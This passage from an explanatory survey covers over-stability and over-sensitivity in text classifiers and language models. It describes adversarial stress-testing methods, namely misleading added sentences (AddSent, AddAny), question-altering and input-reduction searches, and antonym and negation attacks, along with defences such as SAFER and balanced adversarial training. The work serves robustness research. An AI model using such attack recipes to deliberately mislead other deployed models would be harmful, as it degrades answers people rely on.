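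Even "wherefore" does not always change the correct label. A careful reader would not take a long modern passage for Early Modern English because of one old word. If the label describes style, though, enough old words will change it. If it records when someone wrote the original passage, the edit does not change the date, and a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake.

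## Finding changes of meaning that the model ignores

A model is over-stable when it keeps its prediction even though the true label has changed or the evidence for that prediction has been removed. An ordinary test set may not reveal this problem. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, pointed out that a model can score well by relying on superficial cues that are right most of the time. To expose over-stability, researchers have to change the meaning of an input on purpose and check whether the output changes. Niu and Bansal did this by negating messages, and Chen and colleagues did it by replacing words with their antonyms.

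Much of the other early work concerns reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a paragraph. Jia and Liang illustrate over-stability with two sentences. In one, Tesla moves to the city of Chicago in 1880, and in the other, Tadakatsu moves there in 1881. The sentences share most of their words but describe different events, and an over-stable model treats them as the same.

### Adding a sentence that looks like an answer

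Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a dataset of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The correct answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. An F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one and reaches 100 when the words match exactly. The main attack, AddSent, builds a misleading sentence in four steps.

1. **Change the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with nearby words in an embedding space. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
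2. **Invent an answer.** The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here it is "Central Park".
3. **Combine the two.** About 50 grammatical rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Correct the result.** Five crowdworkers each fix the grammar, and three others reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

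AddSent then tries each approved sentence at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that leads to the model's worst answer. A simpler version, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen approved sentence and needs no access to the model.

AddAny instead adds ten words without regard to grammar. It starts with random common words and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that gives the lowest expected F1 under the model's probabilities. It makes up to six passes, adding four new random starting points if the first three passes fail. AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words.

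| Text added to the paragraph | Average F1 of four models | F1 of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested |

Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve models they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

The 13-point drop for people under AddSent mostly reflects how the attack works. For each question, it takes the worst result from up to five versions of the paragraph, and people sometimes make mistakes even on unedited text. With a single version, their score fell by only 3.4 points. When AddSent turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time for models and 27.3% of the time for people.

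### Why a changed answer can be a sign of over-stability

AddSent is hard to place in the two-by-two grid. The correct answer stays the same while the prediction changes, which is the definition of over-sensitivity, and *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) lists added sentences among the edits that preserve meaning. Jia and Liang, however, diagnose over-stability.

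Whether the model appears over-sensitive or over-stable depends on which texts we compare. If we compare the paragraph with and without the extra sentence, the model has reacted to something that should make no difference. But we can also compare the extra sentence with one that would answer the question, such as "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution." The model accepts either sentence as an answer even though they mean different things, so it has missed the change from ABC to NBC and from domestic to foreign.

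If Jia and Liang are right, an added sentence should do more damage when it shares the words that the model relies on, whereas the choice of words should matter less if the model is merely sensitive to extra text. Their data favour the first explanation. Among the questions on which one model resisted AddSent, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, so when the question is short, the added sentence has little overlap with it.

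Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested the explanation more directly on a newer model. They used gradients to estimate how much each word in a question contributed to the model's answer, and examined 1,000 AddSent attacks. The attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed strongly, and 40% of the time otherwise. In one failed attack, the added sentence had "New Zealand" where the question had "Australia". When the researchers changed it back to "Australia", the sentence fooled the model, although it still did not answer the question.

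This explanation fits the AddCommon results less well. Common words with no connection to the question still cut the average F1 to 46.1, which looks like over-sensitivity. A score under this kind of attack can therefore reflect both errors.

Recent language models show both effects too. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant material to 11 benchmarks and tested seven reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 on the clean benchmarks, 70.8 with a random document added, 62.5 with an unrelated chat, and 48.0 with a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the task. All seven models had their lowest average score with these task-like distractors. On a multiple-choice test of social bias, which is close to ordinary classification, Gemini's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 90.0% with the random document and to 60.5% with the task-like distractor.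 Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped the models, but if some of the remaining ones gave a good reason for a different answer, these figures overstate the error.

Two other experiments control more closely for the amount of added text. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the number of distractors fixed and varied their similarity to the relevant material. Similar distractors lowered accuracy on mathematics and especially on analogies, where they suggested a competing rule. They did not lower accuracy in a task where the names in the question identified the relevant facts. *EXCISE* (2026) measured how often a model's answer to a medical question changed when the researchers blocked it from using one sentence. Blocking the question's own distractor changed 31–42% of answers. Blocking a distractor borrowed from another question, which shared no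 content words with the answer options, changed 10–14%, barely more than the 8–10% for an ordinary sentence.

Unrelated text can still do some harm. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1. If the other scores stayed the same, this would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third. The researchers traced part of the effect to about ten attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Blocking these heads' access to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. The experiments used older open models, but training models to reason does not seem to solve the problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open models on logical deductions with irrelevant rules mixed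 in, and the models trained for reasoning were not consistently less affected by the irrelevant rules than the others.

Jia and Liang also tried to fix the weakness by retraining. They ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole training set and retrained one of the models on both the original and altered paragraphs. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, with almost no loss on ordinary paragraphs. They then changed the attack slightly, using different fake answers and putting the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. Against this version, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Repeating only the original attack would have wrongly suggested that the model had become better at understanding the paragraphs.

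### Altering the question until it has no answer

Welbl and colleagues looked for over-stability without the ambiguity of AddSent. They kept the paragraph the same and changed the question so that the paragraph no longer answered it. Their model was BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that includes unanswerable questions, so it could return "no answer".

One version of the attack replaces a name with another of the same type. "When did the United States withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?" becomes a question about Tuvalu. The other version replaces any word with one of the same part of speech, so that "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" can become "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" If x is the original question with its paragraph, x′ the altered version and ŷ the model's original answer, the attack succeeds when the model keeps its answer and

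P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x).

This is stricter than requiring the same prediction. If the change affected the model's output but not enough to switch its answer, the model would usually become less confident, and the attack would not count that as a success. The inequality guarantees that ŷ is still the model's first choice only when ŷ's probability is above one half. This should seldom matter in practice, since that probability averaged 78.2% on the altered questions.

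The attack searches for such questions with *beam search*, which develops several candidates in parallel. In each round, it tries up to η randomly chosen replacements per candidate and keeps the five versions that raise P(ŷ) the most. It stops after ρ rounds or as soon as one version satisfies the inequality. The search needs at most 5 × ρ × η queries, which is 160 for one round with 32 replacements and 7,680 for six rounds with 256.

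Swapping words by part of speech succeeded on more than 60% of questions with the smaller budget, and larger budgets raised this to 95%. Swapping names succeeded on 34% with the smaller budget and 54.7% with the larger one. These rates exclude questions to which the model had already returned "no answer".

In this kind of attack, an edit is valid only if it changes the correct answer, which is the opposite of the requirement for a synonym attack. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful examples of each kind.

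| Altered question | Swapped words | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Has a different answer or none | 51% | 84% |
| Has the same answer as before | 15% | 5% |
| Makes no sense | 24% | 5% |
| Has a grammatical error | 10% | 6% |

If the 95% was reached with the budget used for this check, counting only valid questions lowers the success rate to about 48% for swapped words and 46% for swapped names, which nearly removes the large difference between the two attacks. Both estimates are probably somewhat low, because the search stopped at its first success and may have missed a valid question later.

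Mudrakarta and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model that answers questions about pictures by choosing from 3,000 possible answers. The model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. When the researchers replaced the subjects of many questions with unrelated nouns such as "tweet" and "childhood", the model kept 75.6% of its originally correct answers.

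They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the model retained more than half of its original accuracy. It retained about 44% with no question at all, so this result is weaker evidence of over-stability than it seems. Many answers are easy to guess from the picture, so some of them should survive any change to the question. A test for over-stability therefore needs to include the model's accuracy without the question as a baseline.

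Welbl and colleagues reduced the problem by training BERT on questions with randomly swapped names, labelled "no answer". The success rate of the name attack fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. Searching for the most damaging swaps during training worked less well, lowering the attack's success rate only to 28.3%. Unlike Jia and Liang's retrained model, BERT also did well when the attack changed. When the attack used names that BERT had not seen during this training, the random swaps still cut the success rate from 51.7% to 20.7%.

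BERT's accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 76.0% to 80.7%, but its F1 on answerable ones fell from 77.1 to 72.2, so part of the gain may come from returning "no answer" more often. An experiment with biased training data gives better evidence of closer reading. Each training paragraph contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "How many" question, so a model could succeed by picking out the number. On test paragraphs with several numbers, training with swapped names raised F1 from 48.0 to 58.9. It also raised BERT's F1 under AddSent by 3.7 points, which suggests that the two attacks exploit related weaknesses.

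### Deleting words until little is left

An altered question usually has a different correct answer, but a researcher can also remove the evidence for any answer. Feng and colleagues did this with input reduction. The procedure begins by measuring the importance of each word. If f(y | x) is the model's probability for its original prediction y, and x₋ᵢ is the text without word xᵢ, the importance of that word is

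g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ).

Input reduction ranks words by importance much as TextFooler does, but it starts with the least important word instead of the most important. It deletes that word, recalculates the importance of the remaining ones, and repeats until any further deletion would change the prediction. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated importance from the gradient, as HotFlip does for swaps. They also used beam search to find the shortest possible versions of the input.

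One SQuAD paragraph describes where two American football teams practised before the Super Bowl. The program first deleted "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" A reader can no longer tell which team the question is about, but the model remained just as confident in its original answer. The program eventually reduced the question to "did practice Super?", and the model still gave the same answer.

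It shortened the SQuAD questions to 2.27 words on average. Feng and colleagues also reduced questions about pictures and the second sentence of SNLI pairs. For each task, they then took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and gave the full and reduced versions to different groups of people.

| Task | People's score, full text | People's score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 |
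| Questions about pictures | 76.11% | 40.60% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% |

The model's answers to both versions are the same by design, so the evidence of over-stability comes from the fall in people's scores. That evidence is therefore strong for SQuAD and entailment but weak for neutral pairs. A fragment that could mean almost anything may well be neutral towards the first sentence, so a model that keeps that label has not clearly made a mistake.

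Deleting the least important words leaves nonsense, which may seem odd because in a purely linear classifier it would leave the most telling word. The restaurant classifier is linear, and reducing "The meal was dreadful" left "dreadful". Deleting a word from its input changes a label's score by exactly that word's weight, whatever other words are present, so the order of importance never changes.

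In a neural network, the importance of a word depends on the words around it. Feng and colleagues give an example in which "advertisement" went from the most important word in a question to the least important after one other word was deleted. The words that remain after input reduction may therefore have had little influence on the model's answer to the full question. The method shows that the model can give the same answer without the deleted words, but it is poor evidence of which words the model normally uses.

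Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. A model trained only on complete questions has never had to become less certain when a question stops making sense. They therefore trained the models further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The first sum covers ordinary examples x and rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high probability. The second covers reduced examples x̃ and rewards the model for being uncertain, as measured by H, the *entropy* of its probabilities, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. λ sets the balance between the two sums.

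After this training, the SQuAD model's accuracy was slightly higher, and input reduction stopped earlier, leaving an average of 4.97 words. One question about how Tesla spent an investor's money had shrunk to "did", but now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?" People's F1 on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Training on randomly shortened questions of the same length did not have this effect, so the choice of fragments mattered.

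A model can be right to keep its answer after a large deletion. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts that contained worked examples as far as possible without changing the meaning of the language model's output, and removed 65.3% of the characters on average. Much of that text was probably redundant, and ignoring redundant text is harmless. To show over-stability, an experiment also needs evidence that a careful reader could no longer reach the answer, as in Feng and colleagues' tests with people.

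### Negation in current language models

Negation is a simpler test, because one short word can reverse what a question asks for. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked language models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a suitable answer to the second question, but repeating "Madrid" is wrong. The tests cover facts, logical puzzles and, for models that accept them, pictures.

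Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer on 71.1% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 37.4% for Gemma 3 27B. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than Gemma 3 27B, the best open model in the test.

The questions are less natural than most uses of "not". People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a reader might take the word for a mistake, so the rates may be higher than they would be for a sentence like "I would not recommend it". Yoon and colleagues also removed the 17% of negated questions that GPT-5.6 Luna judged ungrammatical, ambiguous or wrongly negated. Most of these used "never", which can add a meaning about time. Three of the researchers checked 240 questions, and all three agreed on whether the negation covered the whole question in only 77% of cases.

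A model can respond to a negation and still repeat its answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two possible endings. The models preferred the right ending 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, which is close to guessing. Yet in more than 95% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the scores towards the right ending. For example, if "frog" leads "mammal" by 4 points without "not" and by 1 point with it, the model has responded to the word but still gives the wrong answer.

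A test that records only the prediction cannot distinguish such a model from one that ignores "not". The stricter test that Welbl and colleagues used can, because it counts only cases where the model becomes more confident in the old answer. This difference between the tests may also explain why the two experiments disagree about confidence. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been confident in it, since a small change in probability doesn't alter the prediction when one answer is far ahead. The questions that Welbl and colleagues could attack had a lower average confidence than the rest (72.9% compared with 83.8%), possibly because an answer that already has a probability of 98% can't become much more probable.

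The two groups that studied negation give different explanations for the failures, though both could be true. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in the later layers promotes words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" for "amphibian", and overrides the earlier processing of "not". Switching off the attention in those layers raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%. They used the same sentences to choose the best point to start switching it off, so the 67.8% figure is probably a little too high. Yoon and colleagues argue that the processing of "not" is often too weak. In their account, the model suppresses its original answer and promotes a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" for capitals. It fails when the suppression is too weak or when the default alternative is also the original answer.

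Yoon and colleagues used their account to design a training method that requires a larger shift when the model was more confident in its original answer. They trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the six sets of questions. On the other five, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with little effect on ordinary questions. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, raised that share to 99.2%, but only about half of the new answers were of the right type, such as a city when the question asked about a capital. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model handled the negation correctly.

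In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the accuracy of models also differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix or the word "not". A researcher who tests only one form could miss most of a model's errors.

### Small changes to a familiar task

Other small edits can change a task as much as a negation does. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 programming problems from a popular practice website and made up to ten changes to each, swapping words such as "max" and "min". Six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote programs for the altered problems. The researchers ran these programs on the tests for the original problems, so a program that passed had solved the old task instead of the new one.

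The researchers counted a program as adapting to the change if it failed the old tests, and only 54% did. The models probably understood the new task less often than that, since a program can fail for any reason, and the models failed on between 8% and 15% of the problems even before the edits. On the other hand, a language model chose the swaps, and some may not have changed which program was needed, in which case passing the old tests was correct. Models that reason before answering were no more likely to adapt than the others.

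The models often seemed to recognise the problem from the name of the function they had to write. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced that name with a neutral one, the typical pass rate on the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. The original name still described the old task, which was a reason to doubt the altered text. The 34% rate is therefore better evidence of over-stability.

The same caution applies to a second experiment, in which Ismailov and Asanova deleted more and more of each problem's description. They report that 90% of the text was gone by the end, but the procedure they describe, deleting a tenth of the remaining words ten times, would remove only about 65%. Programs still passed 85% of the time when the function name was left intact, while the typical pass rate with a neutral name was 65%. A descriptive function name may be enough for a good programmer to guess the task, so the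 85% pass rate does not show that the models kept an answer without evidence for it.

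## Why curing over-sensitivity can worsen over-stability

A developer can make a classifier less over-sensitive by training it to keep its prediction after small edits. But some small edits change the true label, and the classifier may learn to ignore those too.

In the restaurant example, "dire" is six character edits away from "dreadful", while adding "not" and a space takes only four. If the owner retrains the classifier to ignore any change of up to six edits, it learns to call "The meal was dire" negative, but it also learns to call "The meal was not dreadful" negative. A limit of three edits would avoid this mistake, but the classifier could still misclassify "The meal was dire".

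### The mismatch between distance and true label

Tramèr and colleagues described this problem formally in their research on images. Let d(x, x′) be any measure of the distance between two inputs, and t(x) the true label. The distance is *aligned* with the true label if, for every x,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever t(x₁) = t(x) and t(x₂) ≠ t(x).

The distance is aligned only if every input with the same true label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label.

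Word embeddings often place words with different meanings close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", in that order. Replacing "expensive" with "costly" in a complaint about a hotel keeps the complaint, while "cheaper" turns it into something like praise. Yet "cheaper" is closer to "expensive" than "costly" is, so a classifier that learns to ignore every replacement at least as close as "costly" also learns to ignore "cheaper".

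Whole sentences can have the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence announcing that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Embeddings can still register negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared restatements of a decision with reversals of it. In all 180 ordinary comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did. But people usually reverse a sentence by adding a word or two and restate it by replacing many words. When the comparison controlled for shared wording, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 cases. A training method that relies on distance alone doesn't control for shared wording, so the mismatch still matters in practice.

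Let r* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true label. If a developer trains the classifier to keep its prediction for x up to a distance r greater than r*, and the training works, the classifier gets that nearest input wrong. If r is smaller than r*, the training doesn't protect against harmless edits farther than r from x. When the distance is misaligned, for some inputs no value of r avoids both problems.

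A perfectly aligned distance could solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as classifying perfectly. With such a distance, anyone could sort film reviews perfectly by keeping one positive and one negative review and giving each new review the label of the nearer one. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

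The argument applies only to training that relies on a fixed distance. It doesn't show that every classifier must make one of the two errors, since a perfect classifier would make neither. It also holds only if some of the permitted edits change the true label, so it gives no reason to expect more over-stability when a developer trains on a hand-checked list of synonyms that are safe for the task.

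### Two descriptions of the same error

The research on images began with Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), who divided classifiers' errors into excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They pointed out that the same mistake can be either, depending on the input we compare it with, as with the AddSent attack. When the restaurant classifier calls "The meal was dire" neutral, the mistake is over-sensitivity compared with "The meal was dreadful" and over-stability compared with "The dinner was average".

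Jacobsen and colleagues also built an image classifier that discards no information, so they could turn its internal output back into a picture. One part of that output alone determines the label. When they combined this part from one picture with the rest of the output from another, the result looked like the second picture but received exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 labels. They blamed *cross-entropy*, the standard training loss, which rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability. Once a model has found a few clues that are enough to do this, the loss offers little further reward for using the others.

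Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, linked defences against over-sensitivity to over-stability. In the extreme case, a classifier that always returns the same label is never over-sensitive, but it ignores every change of meaning. A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. Slight changes in shade seldom affect it, but the conversion can make a picture that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4.

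### Robust digit classifiers and human labels

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered 100 digits to make each look more like a different digit, limiting how much any pixel could change on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled these images, mixed with unaltered ones. An image counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, 21 of the 100 images counted as changed. With a limit of 0.4, 37 did, as did 88% of a separate set that one of the researchers had edited by hand.

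The table shows how four classifiers performed with a limit of 0.3. The second column gives each classifier's accuracy under an ordinary attack that tries to change the prediction. The third gives the share of the 21 changed images on which the classifier's label matched the one people gave.

| Classifier | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Agreement with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
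| ABS defence | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS defence | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 0% |

The number of images is small, but the two columns move in opposite directions, and the undefended classifier also did better with a limit of 0.4.

They also tested a classifier with a certificate, a mathematical proof that for 87% of the test digits, no change within a limit of 0.4 could alter the correct prediction. The classifier returned the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered images, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof was correct, but it treated the original label as right even when the digit had changed. A certificate for synonym swaps has the same weakness. If the table of synonyms includes "cheaper" for "expensive", the certificate may guarantee a wrong answer.

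Some results go beyond the formal argument. Even classifiers trained with a limit below 0.1 were more over-stable than the undefended one, although the changed digits lay well outside that limit. Learning to ignore small changes seems to have made the classifiers ignore larger ones too.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a standard test set contains hardly any of these in-between images. A classifier can therefore rely on features that happen to predict the label in the dataset and that small changes barely affect. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, although it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. In tasks with pairs of sentences, word overlap might be a similar feature. Replacing one word with its antonym barely reduces the overlap, so the output of a classifier that relies on overlap would hardly change.

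Tramèr and colleagues reduced the over-stability by also rotating and shifting the digits during training, but the robust classifiers still did worse than the undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that training image classifiers on both kinds of adversarial example still leaves a trade-off, although some mixtures worked better than others.

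### Synonym training and antonym attacks

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the terms "fickle" and "obstinate", tested whether the trade-off also occurs in text. They used two tasks with pairs of sentences, MNLI and QQP. MNLI has the same three labels as SNLI. In QQP, the classifier decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.

Their synonym attack works much like TextFooler and may replace any number of words. Their antonym attack replaces one word with an antonym from the WordNet database, starting with the words that most affect the model's prediction, and succeeds if the prediction stays the *same*. They left out neutral pairs in MNLI and non-duplicates in QQP, because an antonym is unlikely to change those labels.

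They compared ordinary training with two defences against synonym attacks. SAFER trains the model on texts with randomly chosen synonym swaps, and A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training. The last two rows of the table show the researchers' own method, *balanced adversarial training*. The figures are attack success rates against BERT, so lower is better.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
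|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.63% | 57.48% | 21.16% | 44.94% |
| A2T | 21.67% | 56.51% | 14.71% | 36.27% |
| SAFER | 10.61% | 63.33% | 4.83% | 50.10% |
| Balanced, pairwise loss | 26.70% | 35.47% | 16.00% | 22.46% |
| Balanced, triplet loss | 25.70% | 34.25% | 15.73% | 16.24% |

SAFER made BERT much harder to fool with synonyms but raised the success rate of antonym attacks by 5 to 6 percentage points. The increase was larger for RoBERTa on MNLI, from 55.86% to 67.15%. BERT's accuracy on unedited texts stayed within one point of the ordinary model's, so a developer who tested only accuracy and synonym attacks would have seen no drawback.

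As SAFER training continued, synonym attacks succeeded less often and antonym attacks succeeded more often, which also suggests a connection. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects, possibly because the model overfitted to the synonym swaps.

A2T does not fit this pattern. On BERT, it lowered the success rate of synonym attacks without raising that of antonym attacks, and on QQP it lowered antonym success by almost 9 points. On RoBERTa, antonym success rose by only 1 to 2 points. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs for the other methods but not for A2T, so the smallest differences may be noise. Even so, the results contradict their statement that both defences make models more vulnerable to obstinate examples. A2T removed less over-sensitivity than SAFER did, so its side effects may also be milder, but the QQP results show that a defence can reduce both errors.

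SAFER's list of synonyms might explain part of its side effect. Chen and colleagues say they took each word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, with a minimum similarity of 0.8. If they used GloVe without first separating antonyms, some of the supposed synonyms may have been antonyms, as with "expensive" and "cheaper". SAFER would then have directly trained BERT to ignore swaps between antonyms. This would still be a case of the mismatch between distance and true label, but a cleaner list of synonyms might avoid it.

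### How balanced training works

Balanced adversarial training uses a *contrastive loss*, which pulls some pairs of texts together in the model's internal representation and pushes others apart. For each text x, the program makes a version x⁺ with synonyms and a version x⁻ with antonyms. The triplet version of the loss adds this penalty to the ordinary one:

λ · max(0, d(x, x⁺) + m − d(x, x⁻)).

Here d is the distance between two texts in the model's representation, λ is the weight of the penalty, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. Suppose m is 1, the synonym version is 0.3 away and the antonym version is 0.2 away. The penalty before weighting is 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.1. If training changes these distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.3. The pairwise version instead penalises a distant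 synonym and a nearby antonym separately.

Training a model to ignore synonym swaps relies on whatever distance measure was used to build the synonym list. The contrastive loss instead changes the model's own distances between texts to better match the true label. Like the contrastive loss, Niu and Bansal's max-margin training for dialogue models required a gap, but between the probabilities of a reply rather than between texts.

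BERT trained with the triplet loss resisted both attacks better than BERT with ordinary training, and it kept its accuracy. Synonym attacks still succeeded much more often against it than against the SAFER model, at 25.70% compared with 10.61% on MNLI. Because the training and the test used the same kind of antonym swap, the experiment shows that BERT learned to detect antonyms, but not that it would detect a changed date or a negation.

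### Whether ignoring an antonym is always an error

Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the true label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says the weather is great and that we should go out and have fun. The sentence entails that we should have some outdoor activities, and it still does if "great" becomes "bad". A model that keeps its prediction after this change is right, but the attack counts as a success.

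This could create an apparent trade-off. Suppose each text has one antonym swap, and 20% of the swaps leave the true label unchanged. If a defence raises the share of these harmless swaps that the model correctly ignores from 60% to 90%, the attack's success rate rises by 6 percentage points, even though the model makes no new errors. That is about as large as the rise for BERT on MNLI. Chen and colleagues chose their tasks because, they say, antonyms change the meaning most of the time, but they do not report having people label the altered pairs.

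In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) had already found similar evidence with better labels. They used *contrast sets*, which are test examples that people have edited slightly to change the true label. The defence they tested, FreeLB, adds small disturbances to the word embeddings during training. The table shows accuracy, so higher is better.

| Model and texts | TextFooler examples, ordinary | TextFooler examples, FreeLB | Contrast set, ordinary | Contrast set, FreeLB |
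|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 88.7% | 91.9% | 89.8% | 87.7% |
| BERT, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 48.6% | 56.1% | 73.0% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.9% | 95.2% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 55.1% | 58.1% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

FreeLB raised accuracy on the TextFooler examples and lowered it on the contrast set in all four cases. The losses are small, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much they vary between runs, so the two RoBERTa losses could be due to chance. But harmless antonyms cannot explain these results, and the film reviews extend the evidence beyond pairs of sentences.

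Their own method, CLINE, also trains a model to separate synonyms from antonyms. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9% on the film-review contrast set and from 93.9% to 94.7% on the TextFooler examples. These gains, like the results of balanced training, suggest that the trade-off depends on the training method.

### How far the trade-off extends

Chen and colleagues also tested BERT on a second dataset for each of the two tasks in their main results. SAFER raised the success rate of antonym attacks from 67.79% to 77.19% on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, but only from 69.90% to 72.10% on SNLI. When they added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. They left out toxic comments because adding toxic words almost never changed the prediction, so the attack's success rate had little room to rise.

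Another early experiment, in *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021), gave mixed results. It used interval bound propagation to train small networks to keep their predictions on film-review sentences under slight movements in the embedding space. On test sentences built from templates, one type of network's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 29.2% for mixed sentiment, while another's rose from 37.5% to 49.5% for negation. These results are weak evidence about the trade-off, because the undefended networks already did worse than guessing. The permitted movement was also at most 0.01 in each dimension of a space about 3.17 across, which probably excluded most replacement words.

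Large language models make both errors, but it is less clear whether curing one worsens the other. In the programming experiment by Ismailov and Asanova, a descriptive function name helped models cope with missing text but also made them more likely to miss a swapped word. When the researchers replaced an ordinary word with obscure jargon, programs passed the original tests 56% of the time with the name and 46% without it. The same cue can therefore support both useful stability and over-stability. However, the researchers changed only the prompts and trained no models, so this is not a replication of the SAFER result.

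There is also recent evidence that reducing over-stability can make models worse in other ways. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that search systems that compare texts by their embeddings generalised less well after being trained to notice small changes in meaning, such as a negation or a swap of subject and object. Similarly, Welbl and colleagues' defence for reading comprehension made BERT better at rejecting unanswerable questions but worse at answering the others.

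None of these experiments tests whether training a large language model to ignore harmless edits makes it miss more changes of meaning. The evidence for a trade-off in text still comes mainly from BERT and RoBERTa.

### Reporting both errors

Two models can rank differently depending on which error a report measures. On MNLI, SAFER looks better than balanced training if a report gives only the results of synonym attacks, and worse if it gives only those of antonym attacks. A developer choosing between them also needs to know how often each kind of edit occurs and how much harm each mistake does.

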